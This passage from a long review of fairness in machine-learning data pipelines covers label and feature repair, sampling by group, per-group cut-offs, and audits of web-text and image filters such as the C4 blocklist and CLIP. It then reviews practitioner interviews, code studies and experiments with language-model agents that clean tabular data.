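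The fall from 4.2 to 1.7 points is weaker evidence than the failure of row deletion, because the same procedure altered both the training and test labels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the changes to the test labels. The résumés' design supports the claim that the groups should have equal callback rates, but the choice of which 816 labels to change is an estimate. The models were also poor predictors. On the unchanged data, the random forest had an AUC of about 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, and repairing the labels lowered it by about one percentage point.

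Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, changed features as well as labels. They started from a diagram of what race might influence, such as loan amount, debt and the lender's decision. They then replaced each Black applicant's values with those at the same rank among White applicants. For instance, a Black applicant with a higher debt ratio than 70% of Black applicants would get the ratio that is higher than 70% of White applicants' ratios.

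One experiment tested two versions of this approach on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where lenders had approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. On a scale where 1 means equal approval rates, the models' score rose from 0.81 to 0.99 with both versions, while AUC hardly changed, going from 0.716 to about 0.71.

However, they also transformed the test data, so the score applies to a world in which race no longer affects debts or decisions. The method assumes that both groups would have equal approval rates there. A lender who accepts that assumption has a coherent way to prepare data, but the records can't confirm the assumption because they show who got a loan, not who repaid one.

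### Changing who is in the data

In *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) found that more representative training data rarely made models fairer. They call a dataset representative if each group's share is close to a target, usually its share of the population. Their experiments used six datasets on subjects such as law students, loans and intensive care, and they tested the obvious repair when an audit finds too few records from one group, which is to add more.

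Training sets of 2,000 patients were drawn from 48,612 intensive care records, with a group's share varied from 0% to 100%, and AUC was compared between groups. For age, one mix gave both groups the same AUC. For ethnicity and for gender, one group had the higher AUC at every mix. In the Adult income data, changing the mix had little effect except when one group was almost or completely absent.

Their explanation starts from a simple model in which a person's label is positive if a score plus some random noise exceeds a threshold. The noise in group A has standard deviation *σ*ₐ, and the training data contain *n*ₐ people from that group. The expected difference in error between the groups is

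√(2/π) × (*σ*ₐ/√*n*ₐ − *σ*ᵦ/√*n*ᵦ).

This is zero when *n*ₐ/*n*ᵦ = *σ*ₐ²/*σ*ᵦ². A group with twice as much noise therefore needs four times as many records, whatever its share of the population. Suppose A makes up 80% of the population, and a team can afford 1,000 records:

| Noise in A | Noise in B | Records from A and B for equal error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 and 500 |
| 1 | 2 | 200 and 800 |
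| 2 | 1 | 800 and 200 |
| 3 | 1 | 900 and 100 |

A representative sample of 800 people from the majority and 200 from the minority equalises errors only in the third case. In the fourth, the team would need to take even more people from the majority. The researchers also tried a procedure that repeatedly trains a model, finds the group it serves worse and draws more records from that group. Consistent with the fourth case, this procedure often drew extra people from the majority.

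The formula doesn't explain all their results. It covers only the error from having too few records, which shrinks to zero as records accumulate, so some mix should always equalise the groups. But no mix equalised the ethnicity or gender groups in the intensive care data. Those gaps look more like the noise that Chen and colleagues describe, which collecting more similar records cannot remove. Some of the gap in the Adult data had another cause. When Borza and colleagues let their models use more and deeper decision trees, the difference between men and women in the share of positive cases recognised shrank, and accuracy usually improved.

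Where the extra records come from also matters. Research projects often have to recruit through whole hospitals rather than pick individual patients. When the researchers simulated this, raising a group's share above its share of the test data made the models worse for everyone, whether groups were defined by ethnicity or gender. Picking individual patients at random did not have this effect. This is probably because only a few hospitals treat many patients from the smaller group, so a sample with a high share of that group comes mostly from those hospitals.

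Targeted collection has worked elsewhere. Borza and colleagues describe the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948 with almost entirely White participants and produced a formula for predicting heart disease that was inaccurate for other groups. When researchers kept the same risk factors but recalculated their weights using data from racially diverse patients, the formula predicted about equally well across racial groups. In the Adult data, too, the mix of groups mattered when one group was nearly absent. The procedure that draws from the worse-served group also narrowed the gaps in intensive care, though it requires labels and a trial model at every round.

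The engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' study did much better with representative data. Borza's results may seem to conflict with this because the two studies changed different things. Borza and colleagues mostly varied how many people came from each group, while the people in Cowgill's biased sample were unrepresentative of their groups. If a company has maths scores only for women who took engineering degrees, doubling the number of such women won't give a model information about other women. An auditor who finds too few people from a group should therefore check how those people got into the data before asking for more.

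### What the published studies cover

Most research on repairing data does not involve collecting more. Deck and colleagues reviewed 79 papers, comprising 38 surveys and 41 primary studies. None of the primary studies both refined the existing data and extended it, so they offer no evidence on whether a team should clean its data before or after collecting more.

The 35 studies that refined data mostly changed the weight of particular records. Twenty-three reduced the influence of records thought to be harmful or low-quality, and 20 increased the influence of records thought useful. Only 13 tried to improve labels, though a bad label was the whole problem in the care algorithm. Of the six studies that extended data, five dealt with adding people. One of them, Slice Tuner, divides a collection budget among subgroups to improve both accuracy and fairness. The sixth study considered new features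 and labels, but diagnosed problems without offering a method for collecting either.

Deck and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer repair because collection costs more and its benefits are hard to predict. They also note that most of the studies they reviewed treated fairness as a secondary question and tested it in little depth. The exact counts depend on their search, which centred on the terms "AI" and "data". They also followed citations, but the 41 studies include neither Borza's nor the work on group sizes by Rolf and colleagues. The imbalance between repair and collection is too large for a few missing papers to reverse.

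### Correcting the finished model instead

A team can also correct the model instead of the data. *Fairness on a budget* divides corrections into changes to the data before training, changes to the learning algorithm during training, and changes to the outputs after training. The simplest correction after training is to give each group its own cut-off.

This can work well. In the earlier example where 50% of group A and 20% of group B repaid their loans, the model accepted middle-income applicants only from A, and recognised 80% of good borrowers in A and 40% in B. The lender can close that gap by lowering the cut-off for B. For every 100 applicants from B:

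| Who gets a loan in B | Approved and repay | Approved and default | Good borrowers recognised | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High incomes only | 8 | 4 | 40% | 67% |
| High and middle incomes | 16 | 32 | 80% | 33% |

The equal opportunity difference falls from 40 points to zero in an afternoon, with no new data, but there are 28 more defaults per 100 applicants. The lender can see this tradeoff before deciding. An early audit can't show it so directly, because nobody knows how much a repair to the data will change the model until they train it.

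Comparisons of the stages have not established which is best. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (2025) found that practices applied during data preparation generally improved fairness with little loss of performance, but it used only one type of model. *Fairness on a budget* points out that the effect of a correction often varies with the dataset, task, model and protected attribute, as the experiments on cleaning also showed.

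Such comparisons also depend on the labels used for testing. Leininger and colleagues trained models on the original mortgage data with an increasingly strict penalty for treating the groups differently. As the penalty became stricter, accuracy fell slightly on the original data but rose slightly on the transformed data. A benchmark that uses historical decisions as the truth will therefore tend to make fairness appear to reduce accuracy, at whatever stage a team pursues it.

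Separate cut-offs work even less well when the label is wrong. The hospitals in the cost example could have lowered the cut-off for Black patients until Black patients made up 26.7% of those selected. But the algorithm would still have ranked them by expected cost, so the extra places would have gone to the next most expensive Black patients, who aren't necessarily the next sickest. The hospitals would also have needed a measure of health to know how far to lower the cut-off. In the hiring data, the model trained after row deletion appeared to favour older applicants by 3.1 points when tested against the original labels. A tester who relied on those labels would have adjusted the cut-offs to help younger applicants, whom the model already favoured.

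Moving a cut-off can't add information either. In the steady-job table, moving B's cut-off changes which mistakes the lender makes but doesn't help the lender tell B's good borrowers from its bad ones.

A group that is missing from the data is a more basic problem, because the team has no data for setting its cut-off. A small group is also a problem, because chance can distort the measured effect of a cut-off. If the preparation script has deleted B's self-employed applicants because their records were incomplete, the team will choose a cut-off that suits B's salaried applicants and apply it to the self-employed as well.

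## Studies of filters for text and image training data

Training data for language and image models is drawn from billions of web pages and pictures, most of which engineers discard before training. Tables of loan applicants often have a column for sex or age, but this material has none, so an auditor has to use indirect evidence to work out whose words or faces were removed.

### From a web crawl to a training set

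Many open text collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined how engineers turned one snapshot of it into C4, a widely used English training set. The usual steps in building such a set, in varying order, are:

1. Language detection. A program estimates how likely a page is to be in the wanted language. C4 keeps only pages with an English score of at least 0.99.
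2. Simple rules. C4 drops lines that don't end in punctuation, and pages with fewer than five sentences.
3. Blocklists. Engineers discard every page that contains a listed word or comes from a listed site. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a blocklist of sites with about 3.7 million adult entries, from a collection usually used to control internet access in schools.
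4. Quality filters. A classifier scores each page by its resemblance to writing that the engineers consider good, such as Wikipedia.
5. Deduplication, which removes repeated copies of the same text.
6. Synthetic data. Some teams add text written by another model.

C4's rules and blocklist cut 1.1 billion English pages to 365 million.

As with tabular data, an audit of a text or image filter compares the rates at which different groups' data passes. But a clue to group membership may identify the person a page is about, the person who wrote it or the person in a picture, and a filter can treat these differently. Text and image data also have no single label such as "repaid", so an auditor must choose a task for the model before computing base rates or an equal opportunity difference. Training a trial model can take thousands of processor-hours, so most studies only count what the filters remove.

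### What the C4 blocklist removed

C4's blocklist began as a way to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. To measure its effect, Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without it and got 395 million pages, so the list had removed about 8%. They then sorted the pages by variety of English, using a classifier trained on tweets and US census data. The blocklist had removed 42% of pages in African American English (a variety that many, but not all, Black Americans use) and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English.

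The list was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 pages that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was therefore material the list was meant to catch, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage and pages on medicine and law.

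The dialect figures depend on a classifier that makes many mistakes. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to judge texts that the classifier had picked out of C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to be in the dialect, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

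Errors on this scale make the 42% hard to interpret. If four in ten of the labelled pages really are in African American English, a 42% removal rate could mean that the blocklist removed none of those pages and 70% of the mislabelled ones, or all of those pages and 3% of the mislabelled ones. Deas and colleagues have other evidence that the blocklist disadvantaged the dialect itself. Every grammatical feature of the dialect that they tracked, such as "he running" for "he is running", became rarer after the blocklist was applied.

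Removing the blocklist would have raised the dialect's share of the data only slightly. Deas and colleagues found that the classifier labels 0.07% of C4 as African American English, compared with 0.11% of the version without the blocklist. Most of the shortage must come from the earlier filters or from the web pages that the crawl collected.

### Whose writing a quality filter prefers

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for its language model GPT-3. The filter is a logistic regression trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random crawled pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers and matched each school to census data for its area.

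Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though the individual effects were modest. On a scale from 0 to 100, articles from an entirely rural county scored about 7 points lower than articles from an entirely urban one, other things being equal, and articles from areas with twice the home values scored 1 point higher. Together, the school and area characteristics explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

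Subject matter had much larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. The comparison of schools didn't adjust for topic, so the differences in scores may reflect what students in different places write about as much as how they write. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, so a high score didn't mean that a text was accurate.

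Census data describe a school's neighbourhood rather than the student who wrote the article. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) instead used what writers say about themselves. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted occupations and locations from those pages, and ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site.

For most filters, the researchers simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, so a group that loses more than 10% of its pages loses more than average. A GPT-3-style filter removed 33% of pages by home inspectors. One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove English pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names of local people, places and products that the detector handled poorly. Pages from Asia still had the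 lowest language scores after the researchers adjusted for topic and page length. The researchers had already excluded pages that an initial detector rated as probably not English, so the full loss may be larger.

The filters did not consistently favour the powerful. Nearly every filter favoured individuals' pages over organisations', although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. They found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP, and only a small one between an occupation's scores and its prestige. For the quality classifiers, topic generally mattered more than region.

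### Filters that favour different groups

Filters can also have opposite effects. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) identified the people named in samples of Common Crawl, looked up their sex and origin in the public database Wikidata, and applied seven filters. The table shows the percentage of mentions that five of the filters removed. "Post-colonial" is the researchers' term for people from formerly colonised countries and for some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

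| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of sexual words (used for C4) | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Blocklist of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise the losses for women from blocklists and toxicity classifiers, but the quality filters remove far more text, and they remove more mentions of men. By the published counts, women make up 21.5% of mentions before filtering, 21.2% after the sexual-word blocklist and 24.7% after the Reddit-based filter. The blocklist's effect would be larger in practice, because the study removed single sentences, while C4's engineers discarded whole pages.

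Even a small overall loss can be concentrated in one kind of text. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the blocklists and toxicity classifiers removed, but it wasn't among the five most common for Western women in the original sample. An auditor might not object to that loss, but would need to read the removed text before deciding.

In a more recent audit, Deas and colleagues scored texts from RedPajama-v2, a large pool of crawled pages, with 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen of the filters gave lower average scores to African American English than to White-aligned English. Length may explain some of the difference, because the White-aligned texts were about 50% longer and Gururangan and colleagues found that longer articles score higher. Deas and colleagues also selected texts with the same dialect classifier, at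 confidence levels where the native speakers had confirmed fewer than a third of the C4 texts.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on sentences that mention gender or region. A blocklist of sexual words flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. A blocklist of slurs flagged a smaller share of sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than about cisgender people (5.7%).

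These percentages are easy to misread because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention each of two groups, and a blocklist flags 50 for each group. The other filters flag 50 more sentences about the first group and 10 more about the second. The blocklist's rate would be 50% (50 of 100) for the first group and 83% (50 of 60) for the second, although it flagged 5% of all the sentences about each. To measure exclusion, an auditor has to divide the number of sentences a filter flags for a group by the number that mention the group.

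Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. This suggests that the filters remove a lot of harmless text, but the sample deliberately included extra sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the rate across all flagged text may be lower.

### Pictures and captions

Engineers often use CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, to filter training data for image models. They keep a picture and its caption if their numbers are similar enough. *Who's in and who's out?* applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp and kept the 30% with the highest similarity.

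A commercial face-recognition service guessed the sex of people in about 11,000 pictures that each showed a single face. Based on the published ratios, men made up 58.7% of the faces before filtering and 62.1% after it. A second method, which guessed sex from CLIP's own numbers, also gave men a higher pass rate (28%, compared with 25% for women). Among children and teenagers, however, the filter favoured girls. Pictures of people classified as Black passed most often, and pictures of people classified as Asian passed least often. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words.

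The largest effect may be on language. English captions made up about 36% of a random sample and passed the filter 48% of the time, so they would make up about 57% of the filtered data. OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so the filter selects partly by language, though nobody designed it to.

### From exclusion to harm

None of these audits involved training a model on differently filtered data, so they show who was excluded but not whether the exclusion harmed them. Removing text can help a group if the text is abusive, or if its writers never wanted a company to train on it. But a model trained on too little of a group's language may serve that group badly.

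Dodge and colleagues examined whether text in C4 was linked to model behaviour, but did not test the effect of filtering. They asked a model built on C4 294,000 questions about pairs of ethnic groups, and it favoured the answer "Jewish" for flattering questions and "Arab" for unflattering ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The two patterns match, but the researchers note that they haven't shown a causal link.

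Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, ran an experiment that can show cause and effect. They trained image models on three versions of a large Google collection: image-caption pairs with English captions only, pairs in all languages, and pairs in all languages with the captions translated into English. They trained three models on each version, using 10 billion pairs per model. The tests included Dollar Street, which has photographs of household items from 63 countries, and ImageNet, whose pictures are mostly Western.

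| Training captions | Dollar Street accuracy | World landmarks accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 48.5% | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| All languages | 48.8% | 46.2% | 66.8% |
| All languages, translated | 50.0% | 49.5% | 68.2% |

With English-only data, the models recognised 29.9% of items from the poorest households and 62.4% from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global data, the gap was 27.4 points. This is good evidence that filtering by language widens a disparity in the finished model. Some of the narrowing may come from lower accuracy on items from the richest households, because accuracy fell for pictures from North America and Europe. Dropping the filter without translating the captions did little for household items, as the difference between 48.5% and 48.8% is within the margin of error.

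A team that tested its models only on ImageNet would have kept the English filter because it raised the score. Pouget and colleagues avoided this trade-off by training on global data first and finishing with a short round of English-only training. The resulting models matched the English-only models on the standard tests and did better on the more diverse ones. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) suggests a related remedy for CLIP filtering. Training on translated captions gave better overall performance than training on the originals, but only when the whole pool was filtered again after translation. The comparison doesn't show which groups gained.

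The usual argument for filtering is that it produces better models for the same amount of computation, but two studies may weaken this argument. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), researchers trained language models on Common Crawl before and after applying standard filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. Models trained on the unfiltered text eventually outperformed those trained on every filtered version, and this happened earlier in training for larger models. *FineVision* (2025) reports that filtering a collection of images and text by simple quality scores generally didn't improve models either, though more targeted filters might. If these results hold up, a team with enough computing power could keep much of the text that quality filters now discard, with little loss in performance. Neither paper breaks these results down by subgroup, so they don't show whether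 speakers of African American English, for example, would get a better model. The results also don't address the use of blocklists to keep out abuse and pornography.

Experiments like these take a lot of computing. Each of Pouget and colleagues' models took about 40,000 core-hours on Google's specialised chips, so the nine models in the table took about 360,000. An auditor can rerun a loan pipeline with one step changed, but few have the computing power to do the same for every filter in a web-scale collection. Most of the audits also tested filters one at a time. If two filters each remove 30% of a group's pages, the group could lose from 30% to 60% of its pages, depending on how much the filters overlap.

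### Bias that reading the text does not reveal

All of these audits look for groups in the text or pictures, but synthetic data can carry a bias without mentioning any group. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, took stories and computer code written by biased models and removed every example with a detectable reference to the group concerned. Models trained on the rest still gave more stereotyped answers about the group. A reader would find nothing objectionable in any single example, and a count of group mentions would be zero.

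The researchers tested whether statistics on the whole dataset could reveal the bias before training. Their test works as follows:

1. The auditor writes down the suspected bias as a sentence, such as a claim that men make better leaders.
2. A language model computes how probable each text in the dataset is, with and without that sentence as an instruction. If the bias shaped the texts, the sentence should make them more probable.
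3. The auditor repeats this with 20 harmless sentences of the same form, for instance about volcanoes.
4. The test flags the dataset if the average increase for the suspected bias is more than three standard deviations above the average for the harmless sentences.

The test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones, but with so few neutral datasets, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 26%. It detected all six datasets with a religious bias but only one of six with a gender bias, so a clean result is little evidence that a dataset is free of the weaker biases.

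The auditor also has to guess the bias in advance, because the test checks one sentence at a time. The scoring model needs to closely match the model that generated the texts, since models from other families produced false alarms on neutral data. An auditor who buys a synthetic dataset of unknown origin may have no suitable model.

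## Interviews, surveys and code studies of practice

Researchers have interviewed practitioners, surveyed them and read their code to find out how often teams check data for subgroup disadvantage before training and act on the results. These studies suggest that explicit checks are uncommon and that teams often leave the findings unrecorded or unresolved, but they don't provide a reliable rate for checks before training.

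### What practitioners say they do

Holstein and colleagues (2019) interviewed machine learning practitioners and surveyed 267 of them anonymously. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports that the study found researchers concentrating on ways to debias algorithms, while practitioners cared more about collecting data and auditing systems with little demographic information.

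Boufaied and colleagues then interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. Most worked in teams of 4 to 12 people, and their experience ranged from six months to 18 years. The invitations didn't mention fairness, so the sample shouldn't over-represent people who already care about it.

| What participants reported | Number (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Use explicit fairness measures | 3 |
| Use general performance scores, such as accuracy, as a stand-in | 11 |
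| Do little or no fairness evaluation | 12 |
| Have no techniques for promoting fairness | 11 |
| Have no official documentation of fairness requirements | 10 |
| Leave fairness out when weighing performance, usability and deadlines | 16 |

The participants were volunteers from LinkedIn, and even with a random sample of the same size, the true share of practitioners using explicit measures could be anywhere from about 4% to 29%. Most of the measures participants named, such as equalised odds, need a trained model's predictions, so the share using them doesn't show how many practitioners run checks before training.

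Overall accuracy is a poor measure of fairness. One participant said that a model for COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. A model that is right about 86% of the time for 90% of patients and 35% of the time for the other 10% would meet that standard.

Eleven participants described inspecting or changing data as part of working out what fairness required. They plotted distributions, removed outliers or resampled rows. But some of this work has little to do with subgroups. One participant's example of imbalanced data was a dataset with more patients than healthy people, which a team can correct without comparing women with men.

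Noticing that a group is underrepresented in the data doesn't always help its members. A data scientist in telecommunications found too few customers with very high incomes to model them, and treated them as outliers. Very rich customers may not need protection, but a team that treated a small ethnic group the same way would exclude its members.

Other work describes practitioners as more active. *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (2024) reports that teams compare a system's outputs with real conditions, check its performance for different groups and investigate bias in the training data. *Data Preparation for Fairness-Performance Trade-Offs* (2024) cites a survey in which expert practitioners said they frequently modify datasets with protected attributes in mind. Experts may do more of this than the people Boufaied and colleagues reached.

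### What shows up in code

For *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), Das, Uddin and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that use any of 13 open-source fairness libraries, including AIF360. Of 1,885 candidates, 204 passed their checks. About two thirds of these projects applied a library to the data, 63% applied one before training, and 43% applied one after evaluating the model. Most applied libraries at several stages.

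That may be less encouraging for early audits than it looks, because the researchers identified the stages by searching for keywords in code and documentation. In their first example of use at the data stage, a project calls a helper function to prepare a file of comments, and they acknowledge that this function has no effect on fairness.

About 71% of the projects were tutorials or explorations, and only 60 had a practical purpose, such as credit approval. The true share of practical projects may be higher, because the researchers left out those with a single contributor. They also started from projects that mention a fairness library, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many projects never use one.

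The most common way to reduce bias in the practical projects was to change the training algorithm, so a team that measures a problem in its data doesn't necessarily repair the data.

The libraries are also hard to use. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) studies people working with AIF360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, and notes that engineers mostly used AIF360's discussion channel to get help with syntax errors and other bugs. Das and colleagues analysed 4,212 issue reports and comments about the libraries. The users who wrote them also struggled with bugs and installation, but many asked what fairness meant in their situation, which method to choose, or how to tell whether a repair had worked.

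### Careless data handling in fairness research

Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 experiments in 142 publications and found that even fairness researchers often drop small groups.

The COMPAS data on criminal defendants has six racial categories. Of the 59 publications that explained how they handled race, 38 deleted some groups, 20 merged groups and one kept the data as it was. Fifty-three ended up with only two groups. Only the publication that kept the data as it was retained Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

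Many papers also leave out basic information. For half of the 262 prediction experiments, a reader either can't tell which features the model used or has to guess. Ten of the 22 publications using the German credit data report extracting sex from it, although the data doesn't contain the information needed to do so. This casts doubt on the difference between women and men that Biswas and Rajan measured in a German credit pipeline.

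Simson and colleagues then tested whether such choices affect which model looks fairest. Nine publications had used the bank marketing data, prepared in seven different ways. The researchers trained 13 models on each version and ranked them by performance and by equalised odds difference, which compares groups' true and false positive rates. On average, the performance rankings correlated at 0.75 between versions and the fairness rankings at 0.04.

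Some of that instability is unsurprising, because the versions differ in whether the protected attribute is age, job or marital status, and a model that treats age groups alike won't necessarily treat married and single people alike. The result still matters to a team choosing a method from published comparisons, because which method performs best may depend on a preparation choice that the paper doesn't mention.

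The publications date from 2021 or earlier. Simson and colleagues found mostly similar practices in papers from 2023, apart from a rapid move to newer census data. They did not study industry.

### Finding a shift and choosing a remedy

Black and colleagues searched for tools and methods that address unfairness at particular stages of a pipeline. They collected about 1,000 papers, of which about 300 were relevant. They found no tool that both helps practitioners see how their preprocessing choices affect bias and suggests what to do about those effects.

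Tracing tools such as fair-DAGs and mlinspect already existed by then. The search focused on machine learning, fairness and human–computer interaction conferences between 2018 and 2022, so it may have missed work by database researchers. The finding mostly holds even with those tools included, because they locate a shift rather than advise on a choice.

When the lender's script deletes rows with missing incomes, a tracing tool can show that this step removes far more of group B than of group A. The lender could then fill the gaps with a typical income, mark them with a special value, ask the applicants again or drop the income column. To recommend one of these, a tool would have to estimate how each affects the finished model, which usually means training it several times. The recommendation would also depend on which disparity the lender cares about, because a repair can improve predictive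 parity and worsen equal opportunity.

The later library mlwhatif automates the retraining, but the user must still choose the alternatives and the fairness measure, and the library can't collect incomes from applicants. A fixed list of recommended repairs wouldn't work either, because no cleaning method was best in every case in the experiments.

People find this kind of diagnosis hard too. Black and colleagues gave 37 students who had all taken a machine learning class a 45-minute lecture on how choices in a pipeline cause harm. Teams then had 30 minutes to explain a harm in a field of their choice and suggest remedies. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed more comprehensive data collection, without saying what was wrong with the data or whom they would add. The lecture wasn't enough, but without a comparison group the exercise can't show what would work better.

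### Why teams skip checks or ignore the results

The 26 people interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues named data as an obstacle more often than anything else. Twelve mentioned problems such as missing groups, messy records or restricted access. One engineer could see only about 40% of the data from organisations such as banks. Even when a team has the records, the records may lack the column that an audit needs, and privacy law can limit its collection. Public datasets have similar gaps. Of the 36 that Simson and colleagues examined, none recorded religion and only three recorded disability or health conditions.

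Responsibility for fairness is another problem. When Boufaied and colleagues asked who interprets fairness requirements, nine participants named technical staff or domain experts, seven named a mixture of teams and only four named management. Suppose a data team deletes incomplete records and hands the remaining table to a model team, which never sees the deleted people. Because the data team never sees the model's errors, both teams can do their jobs properly without anyone noticing the loss.

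Data work may also attract less interest than modelling. Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) titled their study of data problems in high-stakes AI *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. Black and colleagues found the same imbalance among researchers, who had concentrated on statistical modelling.

Teams that do measure a difference may not know how large a difference is acceptable. One participant said that fairness meant different things to different colleagues and that they had no clear metrics. A tool's default threshold isn't a reliable guide, since mlinspect's would not flag the lender's losses from group B.

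Dodwell and colleagues, who worked at AT&T, propose that a company's specialists in law, privacy and human resources write down accepted measures and thresholds in advance. Project teams would see the relevant guidance at each stage, and whoever moved the project forward would be accountable for weighing the risk. A "bias history" would record what the team found, what it tried and whether that worked. The design addresses several of the obstacles but has not been tested, and the researchers warn that data scientists may ignore a process that is too cumbersome.

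Practitioners also face pressure to ship. Sixteen of the 26 participants left fairness out when weighing performance, usability and deadlines. Six treated it as negotiable, and four as a core value. One of the six delivers on time and tells the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remain, though those problems may still go unaddressed.

The right tools don't remove this pressure. The best-equipped participant, a data science manager, used several fairness measures, broke results down by gender, age and region, and recorded everything in the team's project tracker. The manager still said fairness would lose priority unless someone framed it as a product requirement.

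A finding can also come too late. Black and colleagues describe an investigation of the lender Upstart that began in 2020 under an agreement with the civil rights organisation NAACP and a law firm. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and White applicants. They then tried many combinations of features and found a less discriminatory model that performed somewhat worse. By the time they finished, Upstart had updated its model. An audit before training might have avoided the delay, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

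### What people's accounts can show

Interviews are a good way to learn why nobody acted on a finding, but they are much weaker evidence that acting on it would have helped. One engineer told Boufaied and colleagues that a model became fairer after the team removed columns such as city and gender. Without the measurements, nobody else can judge how much fairer it became or for whom. In experiments by Valentim and colleagues, removing sex or age sometimes increased disparities.

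Surveys, too, can show only what experts believe. *Data Preparation for Fairness-Performance Trade-Offs* describes its survey of experts as confirming that data preparation practices improve fairness, but when Guha and colleagues measured the effects of automated cleaning, the results were mixed.

Answers also depend on how researchers ask. Only one of the 26 participants named lack of time as a challenge in applying fairness, but answers to a direct question about trade-offs showed that 16 left fairness out. Boufaied and colleagues also explained fairness, with examples, to people who didn't know the term. One participant gave much richer answers afterwards, so those answers partly reflect what the interviewer had just taught.

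In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), researchers first asked 11 people who build recommender systems at large technology companies to describe their ordinary work, to see how central fairness was before anyone brought it up. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) checks interviews with 25 professionals against documents and direct observation.

Watching people work can reveal omissions that they might not report. In the experiments with Retrograde and Aequitas, hardly anyone looked for patterns in missing values or explored subgroups without a tool's help. Both experiments used short, artificial tasks, and the same people might be more careful with a real product. Still, people who admit in interviews that they neglect checks are probably more believable than those who say they are diligent, because they have less reason to make it up.

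### AI agents that prepare data

Language models now write code for preparing data, and agents that can run that code and react to the results can clean a table with little supervision. *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) tests this on three datasets with planted errors. The agent explores the training data in Python and submits a cleaned version. It then receives a score for how well a model trained on that version performs on clean test data, and can try again. Agents fixed errors in two of the three datasets, but none recovered all the lost performance.

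An agent that tries to raise an overall score can harm a small group without lowering that score. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the test data and group B 10%, and the model is 85% accurate for both. A cleaning step raises accuracy to 87% for group A and lowers it to 75% for group B. Overall accuracy rises to 85.8%, so the agent would keep the change. The agents in the experiment could identify errors that were visible in a single value or row, but a higher rate of missing values in one group is visible only across many rows.

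Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, tested a different step, the choice of features. They gave ten language models tasks based on seven datasets, including Adult income and COMPAS, and let the models decide which columns to use. The generated pipelines used sensitive columns, such as race, sex or age, about 88% of the time. When asked for simple if-then rules instead, the models used them about 59% of the time. The models did leave out irrelevant columns. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, used 89.1% of the sensitive columns but only 11.0% of deliberately useless ones, such as a person's favourite colour.

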